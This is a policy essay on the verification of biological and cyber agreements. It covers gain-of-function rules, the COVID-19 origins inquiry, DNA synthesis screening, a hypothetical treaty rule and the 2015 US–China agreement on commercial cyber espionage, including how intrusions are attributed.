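Better data would still leave a laboratory's purpose unclear. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a laboratory is a weapons laboratory. Software then finds a suspicious pattern, such as unreported work on a dangerous pathogen together with purchases of equipment for making aerosols. If 90 per cent of weapons laboratories show this pattern, but so do 80 per cent of honest biodefence laboratories, the discovery raises the chance only to 5.6 per cent.

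More powerful software would find more of these patterns, but each one would still be weak evidence. A program that noticed only half of them would find them in 45 per cent of the weapons laboratories and 40 per cent of the honest ones. The ratio between these figures, which determines how much a finding should change the analyst's judgement, is the same as before.

An order to fill warheads would be strong evidence that a laboratory is working on weapons. If inspectors would find such an order at 20 per cent of weapons laboratories and at only one honest laboratory in a thousand, a single find would raise the probability that a laboratory is working on weapons from 5 to 91 per cent. AI could help inspectors search for such an order in a large archive, such as the cache that UNSCOM obtained in August 1995, but not in files that a government withholds.

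There is also little data to train such a system on. Historians know of only a handful of large state programmes, mostly from the last century, so a model trained on them might look for large fermenters and miss a small modern laboratory. The American flyer similarly said that today's weapons programmes no longer resemble those of earlier decades. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) adds that the threat extends to agriculture and materiel, so a system that monitored only human diseases would miss part of it.

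Even governments accused of violations would have to accept the findings of a system "that everyone can trust". Russia or Iran would be unlikely to accept a finding from an American model if they could not examine its training data and errors. But if the model's owners let every government examine it, a government with a secret weapons programme could test its own publications, purchases and cover stories on the model in advance, and change whatever raised an alarm.

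## Gain-of-function research: national rules and what an international limit would need

Because the BWC does not mention research, it is unclear whether the treaty covers an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. Governments have set their own limits on such experiments, often as conditions on research grants. The United States has rewritten its rules several times since 2012. These revisions show how hard it is to define the restricted work, even when a single government writes, interprets and enforces the rules.

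### The influenza experiments of 2011

By the end of 2011, doctors had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases of H5N1 bird flu. More than half of the patients had died, but the virus almost never passed from one person to another, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tested this in ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Each team made a modified virus that spread between ferrets through the air. The results suggested that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but not that either virus would spread among people.

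Both teams wanted to publish. In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The following month, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted a year. A WHO meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a controlled export and made him obtain a licence before sending it to *Science*. Both papers were out by June 2012.

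Nobody verified the researchers' pause, and there was little need to. Only a few laboratories did this work, they knew one another, and academic virologists gain little from results they cannot publish. A secret state programme does not need to publish, so the success of the pause is little evidence that governments would keep a similar promise.

### American rules from 2014 to 2026

In the summer of 2014, American federal laboratories disclosed several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October, the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments with three kinds of virus. Later rules covered more pathogens and set different thresholds.

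| Rule | How it defines the restricted work | Pathogens covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to give "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route" | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | "Enhancement of the transmissibility and/or virulence" of a pathogen, yielding one likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Extra review by the health department before funding |
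| 2024 policy | Similar, but a pathogen causing "moderate to severe disease" could qualify; also nine kinds of experiment with listed agents | Potential pandemic pathogens and a long list of others | Review by the institution and the funding agency |
| May 2025 executive order | "Enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", with seven specified outcomes | Any infectious agent or toxin | Funding stopped until a new policy |
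| July 2026 policy | Work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes | Any agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment | Ban on federal funding; review of borderline work |

The 2024 policy barely took effect. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued instructions for it in January 2025 and rescinded them on 7 May (NIH 2025), two days after President Trump's executive order. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months.

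The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, is the current replacement. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". An experiment that might produce one of the seven outcomes goes to a new review body of officials and outside experts, which normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit American prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

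The policy includes a domestic form of verification. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall within the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, chosen at random. At that maximum rate, a researcher who filed four false statements would have a 68 per cent chance of having at least one audited. By comparison, the OPCW inspected about 3 per cent of eligible plants in its largest industrial category in 2024. Violators can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. But the audits check written statements rather than the contents of laboratory freezers, and the penalties matter only to institutions that want federal money. The policy strongly encourages other institutions to adopt equivalent oversight but does not require it, and a ban covering private research would need an act of Congress.

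The policy is not yet fully in operation. It sets a deadline for agencies' guidance of 120 days in one section and 180 days in another, so the guidance is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the policy under future changes and included no NIH guidance on it. NIH was keeping previously identified projects on hold until its own requirements were ready.

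Scientists disagree about whether the new definition is usable. The federal preparedness agency, ASPR, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the American debate. About half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 were tuberculosis studies that the 2014 pause would not have covered. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

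Definitions would matter even more in a treaty, because two governments could have all the facts about an experiment and still disagree about whether it was gain-of-function research. An earlier dispute of this kind concerned coronavirus experiments that NIH had helped to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation. NIH officials told Congress that the work was not gain-of-function research under the federal definition, while critics insisted that it was under the ordinary meaning of the words.

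### China and the European Union

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, applies to research regardless of who funds it. It prohibits biotechnology work that endangers public health and classifies the rest as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high- and medium-risk work, and they must either get approval for it or register it. Separate regulations require official approval for experiments with highly pathogenic microbes. As written, these rules are broader than the American system, but an outsider would need to see the approval files to know how Chinese officials apply them.

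The European Union has no single law on gain-of-function research. A directive on genetically modified microbes requires laboratories to assess the risk and notify national authorities, which must consent before the more dangerous work begins. EU export rules control listed pathogens and the technology for making them, with exceptions for basic research and published information. Applicants for EU research grants must also identify work that others could misuse.

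A treaty would have to connect a funding ban, a licensing law and a set of safety and export rules. An American university could break the funding ban without committing a crime, while a Chinese company doing the same experiment without approval would break the law.

### Preparedness against accident and misuse

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it helps health agencies know what to look for. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, laboratories searched its genome for changes that earlier experiments had linked to growth in mammals. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic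 Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar warnings from infectious disease specialists.

The critics accept that such experiments produce knowledge but argue that its practical value is small, because a mutation can have different effects in different strains and surveillance often finds a dangerous virus only after it has begun to spread. Publishing the results could also help an attacker. The critics would instead study harmless fragments of viruses or strains already circulating, without creating anything that could start a pandemic.

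Estimates of the accident risk differ enormously. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University started from a recorded rate of about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in high-containment work. They put the chance that such an infection with an enhanced flu virus would spread widely at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They estimated the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions reduced the risk to less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

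Lipsitch and Inglesby may overstate the danger, since their infection rate comes from laboratories with varied practices. But Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because it comes from multiplying the failure rates of many safeguards, which can fail together, for instance when a tired or badly trained worker makes several mistakes. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing infections spread to other people. These accidents justify strict limits on the few experiments that could start a pandemic, though they do not settle the value of any particular experiment.

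### The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19

The search for the origin of COVID-19 tested how much outsiders can learn after an outbreak. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, where a market sold live wild animals and a major laboratory studied bat coronaviruses. Investigators wanted to know whether the virus had reached people through animals or through research. The World Health Organization (WHO) could request records but had no power to seize them.

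A team of foreign and Chinese scientists visited Wuhan in early 2021 and spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The team reported that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said this possibility needed more investigation. The WHO then created a permanent group of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, to continue the work.

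The group asked China for hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, more detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. By the time the group reported in June 2025, China had shared some other data but none of these. The group also asked to see the intelligence behind other governments' assessments, without success. In January 2025, the CIA had said with low confidence that it considered a research-related origin more likely, but outsiders could not check its reasoning.

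The group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident without the missing records. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked for their names to be removed. China maintains that it has shared what it had, and in an April 2025 white paper it suggested investigators look at the United States.

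The evidence for an animal origin was largely public, such as the addresses of early patients and genetic traces from market stalls. Nearly all the evidence that could confirm or rule out a laboratory accident was in files that one government controlled. The inquiry could therefore examine one explanation much more closely than the other. China's refusal does not show which is correct, because it withheld information on both the market and the laboratories, and either could embarrass it. A treaty that relied on requests after an outbreak would leave its inspectors in the same position, so laboratories would have to submit or preserve records before anyone had a reason to hide them.

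### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some useful records are outside the laboratory, with the commercial suppliers that sell researchers custom DNA. These suppliers can check both the sequence and the customer. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies voluntarily began using screening software later that decade. In 2024, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened.

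A stronger American policy followed on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Suppliers to federally funded laboratories must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that a government standards agency has tested. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIH will apply the purchasing rule to DNA from July 2027 and to the machines from October 2027.

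Like the gain-of-function policy, the nucleic acid synthesis screening policy applies only to people who take federal research money. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole American market, as would the mandatory screening that scientists and former officials called for in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the same checks, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this could spread screening without a treaty. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists the obstacles to wider adoption, including the cost of screening tools and the difficulty of covering benchtop machines.

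These systems are designed mainly to stop individuals and small groups from acquiring dangerous material, and would be less effective against a government, which can make DNA in its own facilities and decide how its authorities handle a suspicious order. Secrecy about the system's weak points also conflicts with verification. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, but also want to keep potential attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. An international inspector would need that information to judge whether a country was enforcing its screening rules. The inspector could receive test results in confidence, but other governments would then have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

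### A hypothetical treaty rule

Suppose several governments agreed that no party may conduct or support work reasonably expected to make listed pathogens more transmissible between mammals. The rule would apply to private, academic and military laboratories, whatever their motive.

A rule that ignored motive would be easier to verify than the BWC's test of peaceful purpose, because inspectors would only have to decide whether a laboratory had done a certain kind of experiment, not whether the work was meant for a vaccine or a weapon. But the rule would forbid Fouchier's and Kawaoka's studies as well as the same kind of experiment in a weapons programme. If the parties added an exception for vaccine research or defence, inspectors would again have to judge purpose.

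With the list, laboratories would know in advance which pathogens were covered, and inspectors could concentrate on the places that handled them. But, like the CWC's schedules, the list would not cover anything new until the parties amended it. A scientific committee could act faster if governments trusted it to add pathogens provisionally.

A limit on making viruses "more transmissible" needs a baseline for comparison, presumably the strain that the laboratory began with. Even then, inspectors could not easily test the result, because the direct test is to infect animals and measure whether the virus spreads better between mammals, which repeats the experiment that the treaty is meant to prevent. Inspectors would have to rely largely on records and on comparisons with known strains.

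"Reasonably expected" is the hardest part. One possible standard comes from the American policy of 2026, whose borderline category covers outcomes that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts would still disagree about where to draw the line, and a rule applied to one experiment at a time could miss the risk of a large programme. If a laboratory ran 200 experiments, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a more transmissible strain, the chance that at least one would do so is 87 per cent. The parties would need to consider whole programmes, and to agree on what a laboratory must do after an unexpected result. The American policy requires researchers to stop immediately and notify the authorities within 24 hours. An international version could add a confidential report to the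 treaty's inspectors and a decision on whether to destroy the strain.

### What each source could reveal

Suppose inspectors suspect that an institute doing lawful work on bird flu vaccines is also making the virus spread more easily between mammals. They could draw on seven sources of information.

| Source | What it would show | Secret it would expose | Innocent explanation that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
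| Funding records | Who proposed which experiments, and why | Unpublished ideas; defence priorities | The institute never carried out the proposal |
| Biosafety approvals | The pathogens, procedures and containment that a committee authorised | Security arrangements | The committee approved more than the staff intended to do |
| Laboratory notebooks | What staff did, when, and often what they expected | Trade secrets and unpublished discoveries | The new property was a surprise |
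| Sequence data | How the institute's strains differ from wild ones | Vaccine strains; information about a national outbreak | The changes arose in nature or during routine growth |
| DNA synthesis orders | What genetic material the institute bought, and when | Product plans and business partners | The material was for a vaccine or a diagnostic test |
| Publications | The methods and results that staff chose to disclose | Little, unless inspectors see drafts | A missing paper reflects a failed experiment or a pending patent |
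| Site visits | Animals, equipment, stored samples and the answers staff give | Security weaknesses and unrelated research | The same rooms serve permitted vaccine trials |

Funding records would show early what researchers intend to do, but a proposal does not prove that an experiment took place. In 2018, EcoHealth Alliance asked a US defence agency to fund a project on bat coronaviruses with partners that included the Wuhan institute. The agency refused. After the proposal leaked in 2021, some people treated it as a plan for making the pandemic virus, while others pointed out that nobody had shown that the work was done. Inspectors would need later accounts and purchase records to find out whether it was.

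Biosafety approvals are more useful because a committee normally reviews a specific activity. Since June 2025, American institutions with NIH funding have had to post these committees' minutes online. They must also report serious accidents, and the public can request the reports (NIH, 2026). A draft NIH policy would extend committee oversight to research with unmodified disease agents. A foreign government could learn a good deal about American universities from the minutes, but not about a secret laboratory that receives no NIH money or a country that doesn't publish such minutes.

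Laboratory notebooks would be the best evidence of what researchers expected, and among the hardest to obtain. Starting in 2021, NIH asked the Wuhan institute for notebooks from work NIH had helped fund. It did not receive them, even though it had a contract and could impose a penalty. In 2023, the US health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. A treaty could require laboratories to send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's notes, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. Inspectors could use the code to detect documents later "recreated", as Iraq's were, but could not use it to read the notes. A laboratory could still keep a second notebook that it never registered.

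Sequence data can show a strain's ancestry, but the data's owner may be able to withdraw it. In 2021, the biologist Jesse Bloom reported that NIH had removed early Wuhan sequences from a public archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. He recovered some from copies stored elsewhere. Scientists may withdraw data to correct it or publish it in another archive, so the removal did not prove concealment. Inspectors would want an independent copy of the data with a fixed date.

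Publications reveal most about scientists who want recognition, but a halt in publication can also be a clue to secret work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the work had become secret. This inference would be weaker for virology today, because funding cuts, patents and new restrictions also interrupt publication. For example, NIH's pause in 2025 would have kept some teams from publishing even though they had nothing to hide.

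DNA synthesis orders would be most useful to inspectors when the supplier was in another country, as Iraq's suppliers of growth media were. But an order for a small piece of viral DNA would look ordinary, unlike Iraq's bulk purchases, and inspectors would need notebooks or sequence data to learn how the DNA was used.

A visit would let inspectors compare all these records with the building. If the notebooks listed 30 infected ferrets but the animal-house accounts showed food for 60, the other 30 might belong to a separate vaccine trial, and inspectors could ask for that trial's approval documents and samples. Managed access could limit their tests to strains related to the listed pathogens. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) recommend a pilot project in which visitors collect standardised samples and data while protecting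 intellectual property. They do not argue for a full verification system, and they acknowledge that experts still disagree about whether one is feasible.

Stiefel and colleagues divide a weapons programme into capacity (its resources), capability (its knowledge) and intent (its motives). Capacity is often the easiest to see and intent the hardest. Under the hypothetical rule, inspectors would not need to prove hostile intent, but they would still have to show what the researchers expected. The strongest case would combine a strain's sequence, an approval for the relevant animal work and a dated notebook predicting greater transmissibility. The host would normally hold all three.

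### Classified biodefence

A government may want to know whether a modified virus could defeat its vaccines or detectors. If it does this research in secret, other governments cannot distinguish the research from preparations for an attack, as with the American projects revealed in 2001. The results would be more sensitive than a company's recipe, because they could show an enemy which attack would succeed.

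The 2026 American policy does not resolve this problem for foreign observers. Its review body can consider within 30 days work critical to national security, and its annual public report must leave out information that might compromise it. The policy calls the body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but American funding agencies set it up and its members include officials. The body may improve American oversight, but neither Russia nor China would regard it as a neutral inspector.

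The hypothetical rule would prohibit certain experiments even when their purpose was defensive. Each party would have to give up some knowledge of possible threats and trust that the others had done the same. Governments could instead exempt a few declared defence laboratories and let cleared international inspectors confirm that the work there stayed within agreed limits, without publishing the results. This would require a government to show foreigners its most sensitive biological work, and a government could use the exemption to hide a prohibited programme if inspectors saw only part of a site. A rule without exemptions is easier to verify but probably harder to negotiate.

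### AI-assisted design

AI can propose changes to a genome before anyone enters a laboratory. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. Designing a virus that spreads between mammals is a different task, but the result shows that part of the work can now happen on a computer, where it would leave none of the animal, waste or containment records that inspectors look for.

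The American policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once somebody plans to create the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor developments in the meantime. The exemption keeps vaccine design and outbreak forecasting legal, but a dangerous design could exist and circulate before the restrictions applied.

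A treaty that banned the designs themselves would be much harder to verify. Inspectors would need access to models, prompts and output files, and a company could plausibly say it had generated the same sequences to predict which variants its vaccine must stop. Copies could also remain on undeclared computers. A new design might not clearly belong to any listed pathogen, so the parties would need a rule about how closely it had to resemble one to be covered.

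AI would also change what a laboratory could reasonably expect from an experiment. If software had predicted that a modification would increase transmission, researchers could hardly claim that they had not expected it. But a laboratory could avoid this evidence by not running the prediction. The treaty could require laboratories to assess any modification of a listed pathogen before making it, and to record the software version and result. Inspectors could then check whether a laboratory had built something that its own assessment identified as risky. They would still need physical samples to detect anything missing from those records.

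## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber espionage

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would steal business secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Whether a hack broke the agreement therefore depended on the hackers' motive, which a rule on pathogen experiments could ignore. The agreement did not limit the intrusion tools either government could build or keep. There were no inspectors, so companies, security firms and intelligence agencies judged compliance by watching for break-ins.

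### What the two presidents agreed

The text appears in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Each government promised not to conduct or "knowingly support" hacking that steals trade secrets or other intellectual property to give companies or whole industries a competitive advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) gives the pledge in identical English wording, so the later disputes were about facts, not about different versions of the text.

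Suppose Chinese hackers copy the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. They break the agreement if they pass it to a Chinese company that makes competing engines, but not if they pass it to air force analysts who want to know how American fighters perform. The tools, the break-in and the stolen files are the same in both cases.

Ordinary espionage therefore remained outside the agreement. Earlier in 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. American officials linked the hackers to China. The agreement would not have forbidden this theft, because the records were useful to spies, not companies.

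The distinction suited the United States, which spies widely but says it does not pass what it learns to American firms. China had no way to check this either. In 2014, newspapers citing documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden reported that an American agency had entered the network of the Chinese company Huawei and copied source code. American officials said such operations served national security, but to Huawei the break-in would have looked much like commercial theft.

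The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about attacks, cooperate with investigations and set up a hotline. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. Either government could use these arrangements to raise a complaint, but nobody was assigned to decide whether the complaint was true.

The word "knowingly" left further room for argument. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The White House, 2015), Obama recalled Xi saying that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people on Chinese soil. Obama accepted this and said he could not guarantee the actions of every American. The point was reasonable, but it also gave a ready excuse to a government that used freelance hackers.

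### The pressure before the agreement

China had denied for years that it stole trade secrets. In February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant published a report tracing years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. American politicians who had seen classified evidence said the report was right. Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi that June, but Snowden's disclosures about American spying weakened his position.

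In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged a foreign state's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015, President Obama gave himself the power to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, and that summer news reports said his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese firms. Xi's envoy Meng Jianzhu then spent four days in Washington discussing the problem. Soon afterwards, on 16 September, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

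Standing beside Xi after the deal, Obama said the question was whether actions would follow words, and that he would still use sanctions against hackers whom the United States could identify. Cheating could therefore bring sanctions, but only if American officials were confident enough in their evidence to act.

### What FireEye counted

The best public data on what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, over nearly three and a half years from early 2013. FireEye used its investigations of break-ins, the networks it monitored for clients and automated reports from its products. It counted 262 compromises, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 elsewhere.

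Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly chart counts active intrusions, so one that lasted for months presumably appears several times. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Intrusions dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

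The break-ins continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups entered corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to send them out. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye saw no data leave. None of this clearly broke the agreement, because armed forces also want navigation software and the agreement did not cover break-ins without theft.

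FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly on the networks of organisations that paid for its services. Weedon (2015) reported in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that it had 3,100 customers in 67 countries. These customers were not a random sample of the world's companies, and a hacking group that moved from large firms to their small suppliers could have seemed to disappear. But FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to invent a decline.

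### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began in mid-2014, so the 2015 agreement cannot have started it, though it may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. Earlier American pressure may have contributed to the decline, since the indictment of the five officers came just before it. FireEye thought that the indictment and the threat of sanctions had probably influenced Beijing more than American sceptics expected.

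Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, which brought scattered hacking units under tighter control. His campaign against corruption targeted officials who used state resources for their own ends, and that would have included an officer who broke into foreign companies and sold the results privately. If this explanation is right, theft fell because Xi wanted more discipline, and he gave up little by making the agreement. FireEye treated the agreement as one point in a longer series of changes and saw no sign of a coordinated order. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools throughout, while another stopped attacking American victims but kept using American servers to attack organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

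Some hackers evidently changed targets. Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) quotes Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab, who saw new activity against Russian agencies and technology firms and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to governments and diplomats in the former Soviet Union. The agreement was meant to encourage such moves from companies to governments.

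Fortune's *Data Sheet Saturday June 25 2016* (2016), which reported the figures, pointed out that the hackers may also have become better at hiding. The number of detected break-ins depends on how many occur and what share defenders notice, and FireEye's data cannot separate the two. For example, if the true number had halved and the share noticed had fallen by four-fifths, the count would have dropped by 90 per cent.

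Later evidence suggests that concealment played some part. In December 2018, the U.S. State Department's *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (2018) accused hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security of breaking into managed service providers since at least 2014. These firms run computer systems for other companies, so an intruder who controls one can enter its clients' networks through a trusted connection. The campaign was under way while FireEye's count was falling, but it does not explain the whole decline, because American intelligence agencies with their own sources also saw less activity. Pressure, military reform and better concealment probably all contributed, though nobody outside the Chinese government can work out how much each did.

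### The accusations of 2018

American intelligence officials were cautious about the agreement from the start. Four days after it was announced, a Senate committee asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether it would end Chinese state-sponsored attacks, and he said no. The Diplomat's *Top US Spy Chief* (2016) reports that in February 2016 he was still waiting to see whether it would reduce economic espionage. In a written assessment that month, quoted in Schneier's *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (2016), the intelligence agencies noted that private experts had found limited Chinese activity but had not verified that the state sponsored it or that anyone used the data commercially. By June, security executives and government advisers thought that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

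The American government's public position hardened under President Donald Trump. In March 2018, a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) stated that China conducted and supported thefts from American companies' networks. The finding helped to justify new tariffs, so the administration had a reason to state the case strongly. In July, the US counterintelligence centre reported that Chinese activity continued "at lower volumes" than before the agreement. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* argued that a news report had played down this detail. The two findings are compatible, because China could steal less than before and still break its promise not to steal at all.

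The most specific accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, over the attacks on service providers. Prosecutors said they belonged to a group that security firms call APT10, and that their victims included companies in banking, biotechnology, mining and oil exploration. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the activity "violates the commitment" of 2015. The State Department said the same day only that the United States "is concerned" that it did. Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise to London and another that the G20 countries had made, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

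China's foreign ministry rejected all of this, calling the charges fabricated "out of thin air" (China Daily's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018)). It said the government had never taken part in stealing trade secrets or supported anyone who did (Macau Daily Times' *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment* (2018)). The two defendants have never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

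Western analysts disagreed about whether China had plainly broken the agreement. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, found fairly little evidence of intrusions that obviously broke its terms, and suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement may have encouraged China to work through people it could disown. In 2017, for example, American prosecutors charged three people connected with a Chinese security company with stealing from firms including Siemens, but did not allege that the state had directed them. *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks* describes the hackers in a later American case as working partly for their own profit and partly for the state.

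### How investigators link an intrusion to a state

Attribution means finding out who carried out a cyberattack. To show a breach of the 2015 agreement, an investigator would have to answer five questions.

| Question | Typical evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody break in and take business secrets? | Login records, malicious programs, bundles of files ready for sending | The intruder deleted the traces or encrypted the bundles |
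| Which group was it? | Tools, servers and habits that match earlier break-ins | Groups share, buy and copy tools |
| Where does the group work? | Language settings, working hours, the location of its servers | A careful group can imitate another country's hackers |
| Who directs it? | Choice of targets, employers, payments, private messages | Contractors and criminals also work for themselves |
| Who was meant to benefit? | Who received the files, and what they did with them | A company may have developed a similar product on its own |

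Investigators start with the victim's network. Suppose a chemical company finds a malicious program that sends data to a server abroad. Investigators compare the program with samples from other break-ins and find that two earlier victims had a close variant that contacted the same server. The program's language settings are Chinese, and the intruder was usually active during office hours in Beijing. Both earlier victims made the same specialised product as the company. Each clue is weak on its own, but a group that attacks for years tends to make mistakes, and investigators become more confident as the clues accumulate.

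FireEye's analysts wrote that they never had a "smoking gun" for a group's location, and they thought hackers who planted false clues would usually give themselves away through human error. This is plausible, though nobody knows how many false trails have succeeded. Language settings and working hours are also not independent clues, because a group that wanted to look Chinese could change both.

The charges in the APT10 case gave much more detail about the hackers than a typical security company's report does. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged* gives the defendants' online aliases, their employer and the security bureau in Tianjin with which they allegedly worked. This kind of evidence usually comes from sources that security firms lack, such as spies or court orders for email accounts.

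The last question is the hardest because the evidence is normally inside the accused country. FireEye acknowledged that analysts often cannot tell economic from security espionage without knowing how the stolen data was used. Suppose an investigator is 95 per cent sure which group broke in, 90 per cent sure that this group works from China, 70 per cent sure that the state directs it if so, and 50 per cent sure that a state-directed theft was meant to help a company. Multiplying these gives only about a 30 per cent chance that the theft broke the agreement, even though the investigator is almost certain which group did it.

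Governments may know more than they publish, because publishing evidence can make them lose its source. If American agencies had read messages between a hacker and a Chinese official and then published one, the official would know to change phones. Publishing technical details also helps attackers and may make their next intrusion harder to find. In late 2014, a public report exposed a tool that one of FireEye's 72 groups had used for years, and the group then brought in replacements, some with features to avoid detection.

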